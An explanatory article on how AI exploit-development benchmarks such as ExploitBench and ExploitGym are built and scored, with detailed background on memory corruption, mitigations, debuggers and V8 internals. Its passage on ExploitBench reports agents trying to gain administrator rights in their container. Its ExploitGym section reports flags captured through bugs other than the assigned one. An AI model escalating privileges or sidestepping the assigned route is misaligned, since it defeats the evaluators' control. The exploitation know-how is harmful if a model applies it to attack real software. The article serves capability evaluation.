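# Do AI exploit evaluations give models the tools that human exploit developers use?

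## How exploits are built and how AI evaluations test the skill

An exploit is an input or program that uses a software flaw, called a vulnerability, to do something the software's security rules forbid, such as reading another user's files or running the attacker's code. A vulnerability can remain in a product for years without causing harm if nobody works out how to use it. Exploit development is the work of turning a vulnerability into a working exploit. Security teams do it to find out how serious a bug is, and attackers do it to break in. Researchers and AI companies now also test whether AI models can do it, partly because a model that writes exploits reliably would give many more people an ability that few have now.

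AI exploit evaluations do not always match the working conditions of human exploit developers, who rarely have to work on the finished product without being able to see inside it. Whether this difference distorts the results depends on what exploit development involves.

### From a memory bug to running code

Most of the exploits discussed here begin with memory corruption. C and C++ programs reach their data through pointers, which are values that hold the address of an object in memory, and neither language guarantees that a pointer still leads to the right place. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) models an attack as a series of steps. First, a pointer becomes invalid. It can run past the edge of its object, as when a loop writes eleven items into an array of ten, or the program can free the object but keep the pointer, which then "dangles" over memory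 that now belongs to something else. When the program uses the invalid pointer, a read can leak data, and a write can overwrite something the program relies on, including another pointer. Corrupting that second pointer gives the attacker another error, often a more useful one. Much of the work in exploitation is repeating these steps to turn a weak error into a stronger one.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents, arranges exploit development as a ladder of 16 capabilities, each checked separately. The developer first *reaches* the bug by finding an input that makes the program execute the faulty lines. The next step is to find an input that triggers the error, most visibly as a *crash*. A crash shows that memory went wrong, but it gives the attacker nothing beyond perhaps the nuisance of a stopped program. The developer now needs a *primitive*, a reusable ability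 gained from the bug, such as reading or writing memory at a chosen address. An early primitive may work only inside a particular region of memory, and a later one across the whole process. With a strong enough primitive, the developer takes *control of execution*, typically by overwriting an address to which the program is about to jump, and then achieves *code execution*, where the processor runs instructions the developer chose.

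The early and later stages of building an exploit require different skills. Fuzzers routinely produce crashes by feeding a program huge numbers of mutated inputs, which requires no understanding of the program. Turning a crash into a primitive requires knowing how the program lays out its memory, including which objects are adjacent, and how that layout changes as the program runs.

Some exploits work without hijacking the program's flow. If a program keeps a variable recording whether the user is an administrator, overwriting that one value may be enough, because the program's own code will then treat the attacker as an administrator. The review *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025) judges such attacks to be as harmful as hijacking the program's flow, which defences have made increasingly difficult.

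### The protections in the way

A mitigation is a protection that makes a bug harder to exploit without removing the bug. Four of them recur in AI evaluations.

Each time a program starts, *address space layout randomisation* (ASLR) changes the addresses of its code, its stack (where functions keep local variables and return addresses) and its heap (where it gets more memory as it runs). An attacker who can divert the program then does not know where to send it, and usually needs a leak that reveals a real address.

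*Kernel ASLR* (KASLR) randomizes the location of the kernel, the core of the operating system, at each boot. According to *Kernel address space layout randomization*, early KASLR moved only the kernel's code.

A *stack canary* is a random number that sits on the stack in front of a function's return address. The program checks the number before the function returns and aborts if it has changed, which detects an overflow that writes straight through to the return address. Canaries do nothing against a bug that lets the attacker choose which part of the stack to overwrite, as Kevin Backhouse points out in GitHub's *Cueing up a calculator* (2023), an introduction to exploit development on Linux.

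The *V8 heap sandbox* is a defense in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome. It replaces full memory addresses on the engine's heap with offsets inside a restricted region of memory, or with references to entries in a table outside that region. *The V8 Sandbox* (2024) explains that this blocks an attacker who has corrupted the heap from going on to read and write the rest of the process's memory. To do that, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the sandbox itself.

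Designers of such protections tend to assume that the early steps of an exploit have already succeeded. The V8 sandbox's readme assumes an attacker who can change anything inside the sandbox at any time, and the worst case in the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* is an attacker who can read and write all of the kernel's memory. Each mitigation therefore applies to a particular step, and switching it off removes a particular part of the exploit developer's work. The way to switch one off also varies. On Linux, ASLR is an operating system setting and KASLR is a boot option, whereas canaries and the V8 sandbox depend on how the program was compiled. A developer who wants to study V8 without its sandbox has to build another copy.

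### Agents, harnesses and scores

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It issues a command, reads the output, and decides on the next command, often hundreds of times in one task. The harness is the evaluation's software environment, which consists of the target, the tools, the limits on time and output, and the scoring. Usage of the term varies. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) separates the "evaluation harness", which runs and grades the test, from the "agent harness" or scaffold, which turns a model into an agent by passing its commands to the tools.

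A score depends on both the model and the setup it is tested in. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since superseded, built a primitive inside the V8 engine from 13 of 41 bugs without reminders and from 22 with occasional reminders during the run.

Evaluators use three main methods to decide whether an exploit attempt succeeded. The simplest is to check for a crash, as CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, does. This check is easy to run and its results leave little room for dispute, but it measures progress only up to the second rung.

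Another method, used in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is to hide a freshly generated string, called a flag, where the agent can fetch it only by running code with privileges it should not have. Capturing the flag proves that the agent broke in but doesn't show how, so a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the break-in used the assigned bug. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, only 120 of them through the assigned bug. An agent that gets most of the way to a flag receives no credit.

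Lee and Brumley score the intermediate steps directly by requiring the exploit to demonstrate each primitive. To test whether an exploit can read arbitrary memory, for instance, their grader writes a random number at some address, gives the exploit the address and checks the number it returns. The grader repeats this several times with memory rearranged, so an exploit that relies on one hard-coded address fails. This scoring shows where an agent got stuck, but it requires a grader tailored to one piece of software.

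How an evaluation is scored partly determines which tools can affect the result. A tool that helps only with building exploit primitives will hardly change a score based on crashes, but it could determine whether an agent reaches a flag.

### A working day, and two copies of the target

Suppose an exploit developer is working on an N-day, a vulnerability that is already known and patched. Her employer wants to know whether an attacker could exploit it on the version that most customers still run. She has the source code, the patch, and an input that makes the program crash.

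She first compiles a debug build of the program, with extra checks and little optimisation. Customers run the release build, which is hard to follow because the compiler has merged functions, discarded variables and reordered steps to make it faster. She also keeps the symbols, the data that link machine addresses to the names of functions and variables in the source code. Then she runs the crashing input under a debugger, which can pause the program at any moment and show what its memory contains. With the symbols, she can see which function failed, what values it held, and which object lay beside the one that overflowed, instead of only raw numbers.

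By midday she is trying to get a primitive by trial and error. She turns off address randomisation so that objects are at the same addresses on every run and any difference between two runs comes from her input. She adds lines to the source that print the program's heap layout. She also modifies the program to get past small obstacles, as Backhouse did in his work for GitHub. The program he studied shut itself down after 30 seconds of stepping through it in the debugger, so he built a version with a much longer timeout and added debug flags to the same build.

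In the afternoon she turns randomisation back on, so she now needs the leak she had managed without all morning. She also swaps the debug build for the release build, and some details the exploit relied on no longer match. Backhouse also notes that a debug build can shift details such as memory offsets, and he returns to the original binary when the exploit is nearly working. She runs her last test on a clean machine in the customers' ordinary configuration, with no debugger or printed diagnostics, so she can see only whether the exploit works.

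Everything that helped her see or simplify the program while she built the exploit is a development aid. The copy she opened, rebuilt and weakened is the development copy. In an evaluation, the machine on which the exploit finally has to work is called the graded target. The shortcuts she took that morning did not make the final test less realistic, because none of them carried over to it.

An AI evaluation can differ from a human exploit developer's practice in the copy of the software used for development or in the copy used as the graded target. If the agent has a poor development copy, or none, it may fail at tasks it could manage with a normal one, and its score will be too low. If the evaluators weaken the graded target, the agent can succeed without doing work that a real target would require, and its score will overstate what it could do to software in use. One evaluation can have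 both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

An early experiment shows how easily the effect of giving a model better tools can be confused with the effect of changing the program under test. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, in which a model received a whole source file and had to answer with a single string that would break the program. It could not run anything or write out its reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this unrealistically hard and built a system called Naptime, which gave models a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. They also compiled the program under test with AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that halts a program at the first bad memory access it detects and so turns many silent errors into visible crashes. On the harder memory-corruption tasks, after they had removed an unintended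 shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.12 in a single attempt under the original conditions, 0.26 with AddressSanitizer alone, and 0.32 with the full Naptime system. Most of the single-attempt gain therefore came from AddressSanitizer. The tools mattered more with twenty attempts, raising the score from 0.32 with AddressSanitizer alone to 0.55. The models are long obsolete, but evaluations still need to keep the two changes separate.

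Current benchmarks still differ in what they give the agent and in the target they grade it on. Lee and Brumley let the agent edit, rebuild and debug its own copy of V8, then grade it on unmodified release builds with the sandbox on, which is close to how human exploit developers work. Wang and colleagues supply source code and build scripts but no tools specific to exploitation, and in their main runs they turn off the mitigations on the graded target.

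Tooling parity is the degree to which an agent has, and can use, the aids a skilled human would have for the same task. A list of installed programs is not enough to establish it. For example, a debugger is of little use to an agent if the harness cuts off the debugger's output before the relevant part.

Glazunov and Brand argued in 2024 that a model needs the same freedom as a human expert to form a hypothesis, test it and revise it, or the results "cannot reflect the true capability level of the models". That is plausible, and it would be worrying for anyone who relies on a low score to call a model safe. But a missing aid lowers the score only if the agent would have used it well and could not find a substitute within the limits of the test. An agent with a command line and the source code may be able to install a debugger or compile a debug build, and a model that reads code very quickly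 may get from the source what a person would look up in the program's memory.

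## Debuggers, symbols and debug builds for ordinary programs

Ordinary programs, such as image converters and PDF readers, run in userspace, where each program has its own memory and no direct control over the machine. With permission, one userspace program can pause another and read its memory, and most debugging tools depend on this. Those tools are free, old and well documented, so an AI agent should find it easiest to match a human developer's working conditions on ordinary programs.

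### What one crash reveals

Take a few lines of C with a deliberate bug:

```c
 9  struct contact *c = malloc(sizeof *c);  // a pointer to a name, and an age
10  c->name = "Ada";
11  free(c);
12  char *note = malloc(16);
13  strcpy(note, "buy more milk");
14  puts(c->name);
```

The program creates a contact, frees it, stores a note, and then tries to print the freed contact's name. On a typical Linux system, the memory allocator gives the contact's old 16 bytes to the note, and the note's first eight characters overwrite the address of the name. At line 14 the program treats those characters as an address, tries to read from it, and crashes.

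A developer who sees only exit code 139 learns that Linux stopped the program for an invalid memory access, but not whether the bug is exploitable. A harmless bug, such as reading from address zero, produces the same code. She can change the input and see whether the crash goes away, but she would be guessing.

Next she recompiles the program with AddressSanitizer, the compiler feature that Glazunov and Brand used in Naptime. According to LLVM, the project behind the Clang compiler, AddressSanitizer detects reads and writes outside an object, uses of freed memory and attempts to free the same memory twice, and typically halves the program's speed. The compiler adds a check to memory accesses, and each check looks up "shadow memory", a running record of which bytes the program may use. The program prints a report with a stack trace (the chain of function calls that led to the error) before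 it aborts, as Mitja Felicijan's *Using Address Sanitizer with clang* explains.

For the toy program, the report identifies the error as a use of freed heap memory. It shows that line 9 allocated the memory, line 11 freed it, and line 14 then read eight bytes from it. A student guide from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) suggests using the size of the read as a clue to what the program was reading. Four bytes might be an integer, while eight bytes on a 64-bit machine might well be a pointer, as it is here.

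The line numbers come from symbols. In a similar program in the documentation for Huawei's Kunpeng processors, a compiler option that adds debugging information puts the file, line and function into the stack trace. Without it, the developer gets addresses and has to match them to the source herself.

AddressSanitizer also delays the reuse of freed memory, so in the sanitized run the note goes somewhere else and never overlaps the contact. The developer learns what the mistake is, but she doesn't see that in a normal run the text of the note ends up as a pointer. The sanitizer is therefore much more useful for reaching and triggering a bug than for building a primitive.

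She runs the ordinary build under gdb, the standard debugger on Linux, to see the overlap. When the program crashes, gdb stops it there so that she can inspect its state. With symbols, she can print `c->name` and get the value 0x65726f6d20797562. Those bytes are the character codes for "buy more", in reverse because the processor stores the lowest byte first. Whoever writes the note therefore chooses the address the program reads from, which could be the start of a primitive. Without symbols, the same bytes are there, but she has to work out from the machine instructions which of them the program was using as a pointer and what they used to be.

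Plain gdb shows memory as numbers. Exploit developers often extend it with pwndbg, a plugin that can display the heap as a list of blocks, with the freed ones in the order in which the allocator will reuse them. If she paused the program after line 11, she would see the contact's block at the front of its list and could predict that the next request for 16 bytes would get it. In a real program with thousands of blocks, making and testing such predictions can be much of the work. RWTH Aachen, a German technical university, lists pwndbg in its set-up guide for hacking competitions, along with pwntools (a Python library for writing exploits) and strace and ltrace (which log a program's calls to the operating system and to shared libraries).

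The last tool, rr, records one run of a program and replays it exactly, with the same addresses each time. The replay can go backwards. From the crash at line 14, the developer sets a watch on `c->name` and runs in reverse to its last change, the copy on line 13. With gdb alone, she would restart the program and guess where to stop. If a bug appears in only one run out of fifty, a recording may save her an afternoon. But rr needs the processor's performance counters, and many cloud machines do not expose them.

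A capable model would spot the toy bug by reading the code. Real bugs are harder because the code that frees an object and the code that later uses it may be in different files, and which object takes the freed one's place depends on everything the program did in between. Even so, models can sometimes do without aids that people would badly miss. Anthropic notes that scarce reverse-engineering expertise was historically the main bottleneck in exploiting N-days. It gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 21 Windows kernel patches, for which no source code is available, and the model produced eight complete exploit chains. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a test of reverse engineering without source code, compared with 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result shows how much better the models would have done with source code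 and symbols, but a missing aid clearly hinders some models more than others.

### Why the release build can behave differently

Optimisation makes the release build harder to follow and changes where the program keeps its data. A debug build usually gives each variable its own place in memory, whereas an optimising compiler keeps many variables in processor registers. This changes the stack layout, so the distance from an overflowing array to the value the exploit developer wants to overwrite can differ between the two builds.

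A debug build can also change the heap. Suppose the debug build of the toy program puts 16 bytes of bookkeeping at the front of every contact, a common way to catch mistakes, so that each contact takes 32 bytes. The standard Linux allocator keeps freed blocks of different sizes on separate lists, so the note no longer gets the contact's old block. The name pointer stays in the freed memory, and the program prints "Ada" and exits normally. The same bug crashes the release build, but a developer who had tested only the debug build might decide that it was harmless.

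Optimisation could also move the crash or make it disappear. Line 14 breaks the rules of C, and compilers are allowed to assume that programs obey those rules. An optimising compiler can therefore make the program read the name earlier, or discard code that matters only if the contact and the note overlap.

ExploitGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, includes a V8 bug whose supplied input crashes only a debug build, where it fails an internal check. On the release build, the same input produces an ordinary JavaScript error. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, first confirmed that the release build showed no memory corruption. It then used what the failed check revealed about the cause to find an input that did corrupt memory there. Everything the model built afterwards had to work on the release build.

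Symbols by themselves cause none of these differences, because Linux does not load the debugging information into memory when the program runs. A developer can therefore compile with full optimisation and still have names and line numbers, although the debugger will report some variables as "optimized out". This is often the most useful build for developing the later stages of an exploit. The debugger still changes the conditions a little, because gdb by default turns off address randomisation for programs it starts.

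### ExploitGym's tasks and results

ExploitGym, published in May 2026, is the largest public test of whether agents can turn known bugs in ordinary programs into code execution. Its original version has 898 tasks: 520 in userspace, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Most of the userspace bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. Wang and colleagues added bugs that people had found in the same projects by other means, such as code audits. They left out programs that let any user run commands, such as script interpreters, because an agent could reach the flag in those without corrupting memory.

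In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives the vulnerable source code with its build scripts, a description of the bug, an input that triggers it, the compiled program and a script that launches it. It also gets the address of a remote target, a second copy of the program running in a separate container (an isolated environment on the same machine). Only that copy holds the flag. The agent can directly inspect its development copy, as a human exploit developer would, but not the graded target.

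OSS-Fuzz compiles its programs with sanitizers, which abort a program at the first memory error, so an exploit cannot continue past it. Wang and colleagues therefore rebuilt the userspace targets without sanitizers. To get a sanitizer report, an agent has to compile its own copy with sanitizers from the supplied source.

An exploit that works locally can still fail on the remote target. In *php2shell*, an autumn 2026 experiment by the security firm Hacktron, five models received a working exploit for the programming language PHP and had to adapt it to a production installation of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, got code running locally but failed on the remote target after more than 20 hours. Claude Mythos 5.1 captured the flag in 3 hours 28 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 hours 10 minutes. Grading only the local results would not have shown this difference.

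In ExploitGym's main runs, each agent had one attempt at each task, with two hours, four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Each model worked through a command-line coding agent, usually its own developer's, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Mitigations were off, and agents succeeded much less often with them on. The developers' usual safety filters were also off, though a model could still refuse on its own.

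The table gives the successes of the three strongest models, with the share of tasks in each group. It counts only flags captured through the assigned bug.

| Tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace (520) | 107 (21%) | 71 (14%) | 38 (7%) |
| V8 (185) | 38 (21%) | 27 (15%) | 15 (8%) |
| Linux kernel (193) | 12 (6%) | 22 (11%) | 1 (1%) |
| All (898) | 157 (17%) | 120 (13%) | 54 (6%) |

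No other model had more than 15 successes. The two leaders also solved different tasks, with 56 solved only by Mythos Preview and 26 only by GPT-5.5.

Two AI judges checked each captured flag, and human reviewers settled their disagreements. Two of the researchers labelled 58 runs by hand. The GPT-5.5 judge matched their labels on all 58, and the Claude Opus 4.6 judge matched them on 56. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials itself, with Claude as the only judge.

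It is unclear whether all models had the same prompts in those runs. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the prompts were identical, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview got adjusted prompting through an extra instruction file. That difference could matter for a close comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but it could hardly explain the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which had 15 successes.

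Wang and colleagues attribute the broad success on userspace tasks partly to richer tooling, and call V8 substantially harder. Models succeeded on more userspace tasks than V8 tasks, but there were almost three times as many userspace tasks, and the three strongest models succeeded on about the same share of each group. It is therefore hard to tell from the userspace results how much better tools helped. They may still matter, because the two groups contain different kinds of bug and some bugs may be impossible to exploit.

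### Newer versions and scores

The benchmark has shrunk slightly since May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports 869 tasks: 502 in userspace, 181 in V8 and 186 in the kernel. The publication page for the version accepted at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, still gives 898. Percentages from May and September are therefore based on slightly different sets of tasks.

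Scores rose quickly in those few months. In September, OpenAI reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It listed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at 30.4%, Mythos 5 at 28.4% and Claude Opus 5 at 22.0%. Both companies have since released newer models.

Part of the rise may come from changes in the test. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol without the six-hour limit, which had become optional by then, though it says this had little effect because the models work fast. Anthropic reports results for both two and six hours, and it let each model judge its own exploits. According to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, OpenAI scored the older GPT-5.5 at 25.95%, almost twice its 13% in the original paper. More time, different prompts or a different set of tasks could each explain some of that increase. Because one model's score can nearly double between two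 reports, a difference of a few points between models from different laboratories means little.

### The tools within an agent's reach

Wang and colleagues list the lack of specialist tools as a limitation of their benchmark, and say that adding them might raise success rates. The agents were much better equipped than this suggests, though. The network rules block most of the internet to keep agents from looking up solutions, but they let agents install packages from Ubuntu's software repositories and from PyPI, the main source of Python packages. Ubuntu's repositories contain gdb, rr and compilers that support AddressSanitizer, and PyPI has pwntools. Agents also get the source code and build scripts, so they can make a debug build, a sanitized build or an optimised build with symbols.

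The heap viewer is less certain to be available. RWTH Aachen's guide has instructions for installing pwndbg through the package manager Nix or by copying its code from GitHub, but neither source is named in ExploitGym's rules. An agent without pwndbg could still print the relevant memory in gdb or write a short script that goes through the allocator's lists. An experienced person could do the same but would probably find it tedious. A model can write such a script in seconds if it knows the allocator's format.

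Installing gdb also does not guarantee that it will work. Docker, which runs ExploitGym's containers, restricts what processes may do to one another. Under its usual settings on a recent Linux system, a debugger can start a program and control it from the beginning, but it may need an additional permission to attach to a process that is already running. In notes on debugging practice targets, the practitioner ir0nstone installs gdb in the container and then explicitly grants that permission. For many userspace tasks, an agent can avoid the restriction by using the launch script to start the program under gdb, because a typical OSS-Fuzz target reads one input and stops. This would be harder with a long-running service. Some ExploitGym runs used rented Google Cloud machines, so rr may not have worked in every run, even where it installed successfully.

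Installing tools also takes time. A professional would start with a debugger already configured, while the agent has to think of the tool, install it and perhaps rebuild the program within its two hours. For a small C library this might take a few minutes. The bigger problem may be that the agent never thinks of using a debugger. The prompt described the environment and the goal briefly, so the benchmark partly measured whether the agent would decide to open one. That is reasonable for testing what a model does when left alone, but the results are a poor guide to what the model could do for an attacker who had prepared the workspace.

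The recorded failures had several causes. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they decided the bug was not exploitable. Better tools might have changed some of those judgements, since a view of the heap can reveal a useful neighbouring object that is hard to find in the source. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, which a debugger would not have prevented. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%, and a faster way of finding the cause of a crash could plausibly have helped them finish more.

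In a few runs, the strongest agents concluded that the assigned bug was a dead end and set up their own fuzzing to look for another. An agent that can do that can probably install gdb when it sees a need. For userspace programs, then, ExploitGym comes fairly close to allowing the same tools that human exploit developers use, and the missing specialist tools probably lower strong models' scores only modestly. Weaker models could lose more, because they are less likely to notice what they lack or to build a replacement. Someone could test this estimate by checking the run transcripts for how often agents opened a debugger, what they looked at, and how many gave up on a bug without ever having watched it run.

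## Inspecting the V8 JavaScript engine

A bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, is valuable to attackers because they only have to get the victim to visit a page. V8 is a userspace program written in C++, so gdb, symbols and AddressSanitizer all work on it, but they show less than they would for an image converter. An exploit developer mostly wants to see JavaScript objects and the machine code V8 has just generated, and gdb by itself can't interpret either.

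### Why a plain debugger shows so little

Take the JavaScript object `{ x: 1, y: 2 }`. In C, a structure with these two fields would normally be two adjacent numbers, 1 and 2. In the 64-bit V8 that Chrome uses, the object takes up five 32-bit words. In a debugger they might look like this (the addresses are invented):

```
0x2b5c00049a30:  0x00100b2d  0x000007bd  0x000007bd  0x00000002  0x00000004
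```

The last two words are the numbers. V8 stores a small integer doubled, which leaves its lowest bit at zero, and sets the lowest bit of a pointer to one so that it can tell the two apart. The first three words are therefore pointers, which V8 *compresses* to save memory. It keeps its heap in a four-gigabyte region and stores only an object's distance from the start. To follow the first pointer, the developer has to remove the marker bit and add the region's starting address, 0x2b5c00000000, which appears nowhere in the object.

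The object's first word points to its *map*, V8's record of which properties the object has and where they are. Many V8 bugs are type confusions, in which the engine treats one kind of object as if it had another's layout, so developers often want to check the map first.

V8's garbage collector, which reclaims the memory of objects that the script can no longer reach, also moves objects. It copies recently created objects that are still reachable to a new place and reuses the whole old area. It updates V8's own pointers to them, but it can't update an address in the developer's notes or one that an exploit has saved as an ordinary number. If the developer told gdb to watch an object's old address, gdb may now be watching a different object.

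The third difficulty is that much of the code doesn't exist when the program starts. V8 first translates a JavaScript function into bytecode, which an interpreter runs. If the script calls the function often, V8 compiles it to machine code specialised for the kinds of value it has received so far. This is called just-in-time (JIT) compilation. A function that has only added small integers can become little more than an addition instruction and a check that the inputs are integers. If the script later passes it a string, the check fails and V8 returns to the bytecode. V8 has several JIT compilers, and those that take longer to compile a function produce faster code.

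If a JIT compiler leaves out a necessary check, the code it generates has a security bug. An exploit developer cannot set a breakpoint in that code before V8 has generated it, and V8's symbols cover the compiler but not the code it generates. The bug may also appear only if V8 compiles the function at a particular moment, after the function has received particular values.

### The d8 shell and natives syntax

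Exploit developers usually begin outside the browser, in d8, which V8's *Using D8* calls the project's "minimalist debug shell". It runs JavaScript from a file or a prompt, without a page, a network connection or the browser's other processes. Its documented `load()` function runs a second script in the same context, so developers can keep helper functions in a separate file.

The developer compiles d8 as both a debug build and a release build. V8's debug build has extra checks that stop the process if a condition that should always hold is false. An intermediate build, `optdebug`, keeps these checks but optimises the C++ code. V8's documentation uses `optdebug` in its examples.

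Starting d8 with the flag `--allow-natives-syntax` lets scripts call extra functions that give access to V8's internals. Their names begin with a percent sign. v8pedia's *d8 & debugging tools*, an unofficial guide, demonstrates several of them on a function that adds two numbers. `%OptimizeFunctionOnNextCall` makes V8 compile the function at the next call instead of waiting until it has run many times. `%GetOptimizationStatus` returns a number that encodes whether V8 has compiled the function and with which compiler. With these two functions, a developer can reproduce a bug in compiled code on the first attempt and confirm that the code was compiled.

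`%DebugPrint` shows how V8 has stored a value. For the object above, an abridged printout from a debug build would look roughly like this:

```
DebugPrint: 0x2b5c00049a31: [JS_OBJECT_TYPE]
 - map: 0x2b5c00100b2d <Map[20](HOLEY_ELEMENTS)> [FastProperties]
 - elements: 0x2b5c000007bd <FixedArray[0]>
 - properties: 0x2b5c000007bd <FixedArray[0]>
 - All own properties: {
    #x: 1 (const data field 0), location: in-object
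    #y: 2 (const data field 1), location: in-object
 }
```

This printout decodes the same five words. It gives full addresses in place of compressed ones, and the 20 in the map line is the object's size in bytes. The two empty arrays are where V8 would put numbered elements and any properties that didn't fit in the object. The last lines show that `x` and `y` are stored in the object itself, in that order. A developer who suspects a type confusion can compare this layout with the one the faulty code expects.

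How much `%DebugPrint` shows depends on the build. In *how to run v8 in debug mode*, 杨亮 (2019) asked V8's user mailing list why the function printed only one line. Replies advised passing the flag and building d8 in debug mode. V8 also has a compile-time option that includes the full printer in an optimised build, which is useful once the debug build's internal checks get in the way.

`%DebugPrint` works only where the JavaScript code calls it. To inspect an object at other times, such as while V8 is compiling a function, developers use a script in V8's source tree that adds commands to gdb. The `job` command prints the object at a given address, much as `%DebugPrint` does. `jst` prints the JavaScript call stack, and `jco` shows which piece of generated code an address belongs to. These commands run V8's own printing functions inside the paused process. If the developer has deliberately corrupted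 an object, the printing function may crash on it, in which case she has to read the object's raw memory.

The workshop outline in *Attacking v8 zero to exploit* (Esage, 2024) shows when a practitioner uses these aids. Participants first build release and debug versions of V8 and set up debugging. After studying the patch, they examine the crash with V8's built-in introspection tools, then in a debugger with breakpoints, and then with debugging logic they add themselves. They start developing the exploit only after these steps.

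### Why these scripts fail in a browser

Natives syntax is normally off in Chrome. Without the flag, the percent sign in JavaScript is only the remainder operator, as in `7 % 3`, and needs a value on its left. A line that starts with `%DebugPrint(o)` is therefore a syntax error. V8 checks a script's syntax before running it, so the browser rejects the whole script, including the lines above the error. A developer can start her own copy of Chrome with the flag, but an attacker controls only the web page, not how the victim's browser was started.

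Removing the printing functions from a finished exploit is easy, because nothing depends on them. Removing the functions that force compilation is harder, because the exploit then has to call the target function until V8 compiles it, and the garbage collector may move objects in the meantime. Chrome can also compile in the background while the script continues, so the point at which the compiled code takes over varies from run to run. A developer who forced compilation while writing the exploit still has to make it work without those functions, just as one who turned off address randomisation has to make the exploit work with it on.

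An AI model could easily use natives syntax where it won't work. V8's public tests use it heavily, so a model has probably seen many scripts that work in d8 but would fail in every browser.

### ExploitBench's version of the set-up

ExploitBench comes closest of the published harnesses to the way people work on V8. Lee and Brumley chose 41 N-days in the engine. Google's reward programme pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a bug against the deployed version of V8, including bugs Google has already patched, so the tasks resemble work that people are paid to do.

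For each bug, the agent gets V8's source code as it was just before the fix, a short description and the patch. The container also holds five builds of the vulnerable engine: debug and release, each with and without AddressSanitizer, and one that records which lines of the source a script has executed. It also has four builds of the fixed engine, so the agent can run the same script before and after the patch. V8 is slow to compile, so having these builds ready saves the agent a lot of time.

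The compilers, gdb and pwndbg are already installed, and the prompt tells the agent that it may use pwndbg. To edit V8, for instance by adding lines that print what a compiler is doing, the agent presumably has to use the shell or work in a copy, because its file-writing tool reaches only a scratch directory. The agent can add few other tools. Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts and found agents trying to run the system's package installer with administrator rights, which the container refused. The container has no network access in the version of their benchmark that Generality Labs adapted for the evaluation framework Inspect. This probably hinders the agent little, because the main tools are there from the start.

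The prompt also addresses the natives-syntax problem by telling the agent not to use percent-sign functions where the flag is off. A set-up command returns the exact options the grader will use to start d8. An agent can therefore use these functions to force compilation while it investigates, and it knows to stop using them before it submits.

None of the agent's changes carry over to the graded target, which has the sandbox and the other standard mitigations on. The target differs slightly from an ordinary release build. Lee and Brumley added about a thousand lines of C++ for the grader's challenges, disabled d8's file functions so that scripts can't read the answers from disk, and prevented scripts from faking a crash by quitting with a crash's exit code.

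The agent has one advantage over a human developer, who has to write tests to find out whether a primitive works. The agent can submit any number of scripts, and after each one the grader reports which of the 16 capabilities, or flags, the script has demonstrated. But the reports don't include reasons for failures, so the agent still needs the debugger to find out what went wrong.

### Where the models stopped

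The 16 flags fall into five tiers, and the table splits the top tier in two. For four of the nine models, it gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which the model earned at least one flag at a given stage. Each model had three runs per bug under the benchmark's standard agent program, without reminders, and a flag from any run counts.

| Stage | What the script has to do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
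|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (2 flags) | Run the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggering (3) | Make the vulnerable build fail where the fixed one doesn't | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Engine primitives (4) | Locate or forge objects, or read and write memory, inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| General primitives (5) | Leak real addresses, or read and write outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
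| Control of execution (1) | Make the processor jump to an address chosen by the grader | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code execution (1) | Run its own instructions to set a random name chosen by the grader | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, reached code execution on 18 bugs. None of the eight public models reached it on any bug, though GPT-5.5 did once in a separate set of runs with OpenAI's own command-line agent. The coverage row is a weak measure of skill because the agent has the patch, and many patches include a test that runs the faulty code.

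All the models had the same debuggers and builds, so access to tools can't explain the gap between Mythos Preview and the rest. Some models may have used the tools better than others, and the scores don't separate that skill from the ability to reason about the bug. The result does show that the tasks were possible with the tools provided.

Mythos Preview also exploited one bug using a plan that, according to Lee, he and the person who wrote the original exploit had discussed and dismissed as too complex (quoted in Cheng and colleagues). The model's exploit worked almost every time, whereas publicly known exploits for that bug worked only some of the time.

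Accounts differ on who ran these tests. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for using its models but was not involved in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. This matters less because a program, rather than a person or a model, grades the exploits, but the comparison between companies is not quite as independent as Lee and Brumley's paper suggests.

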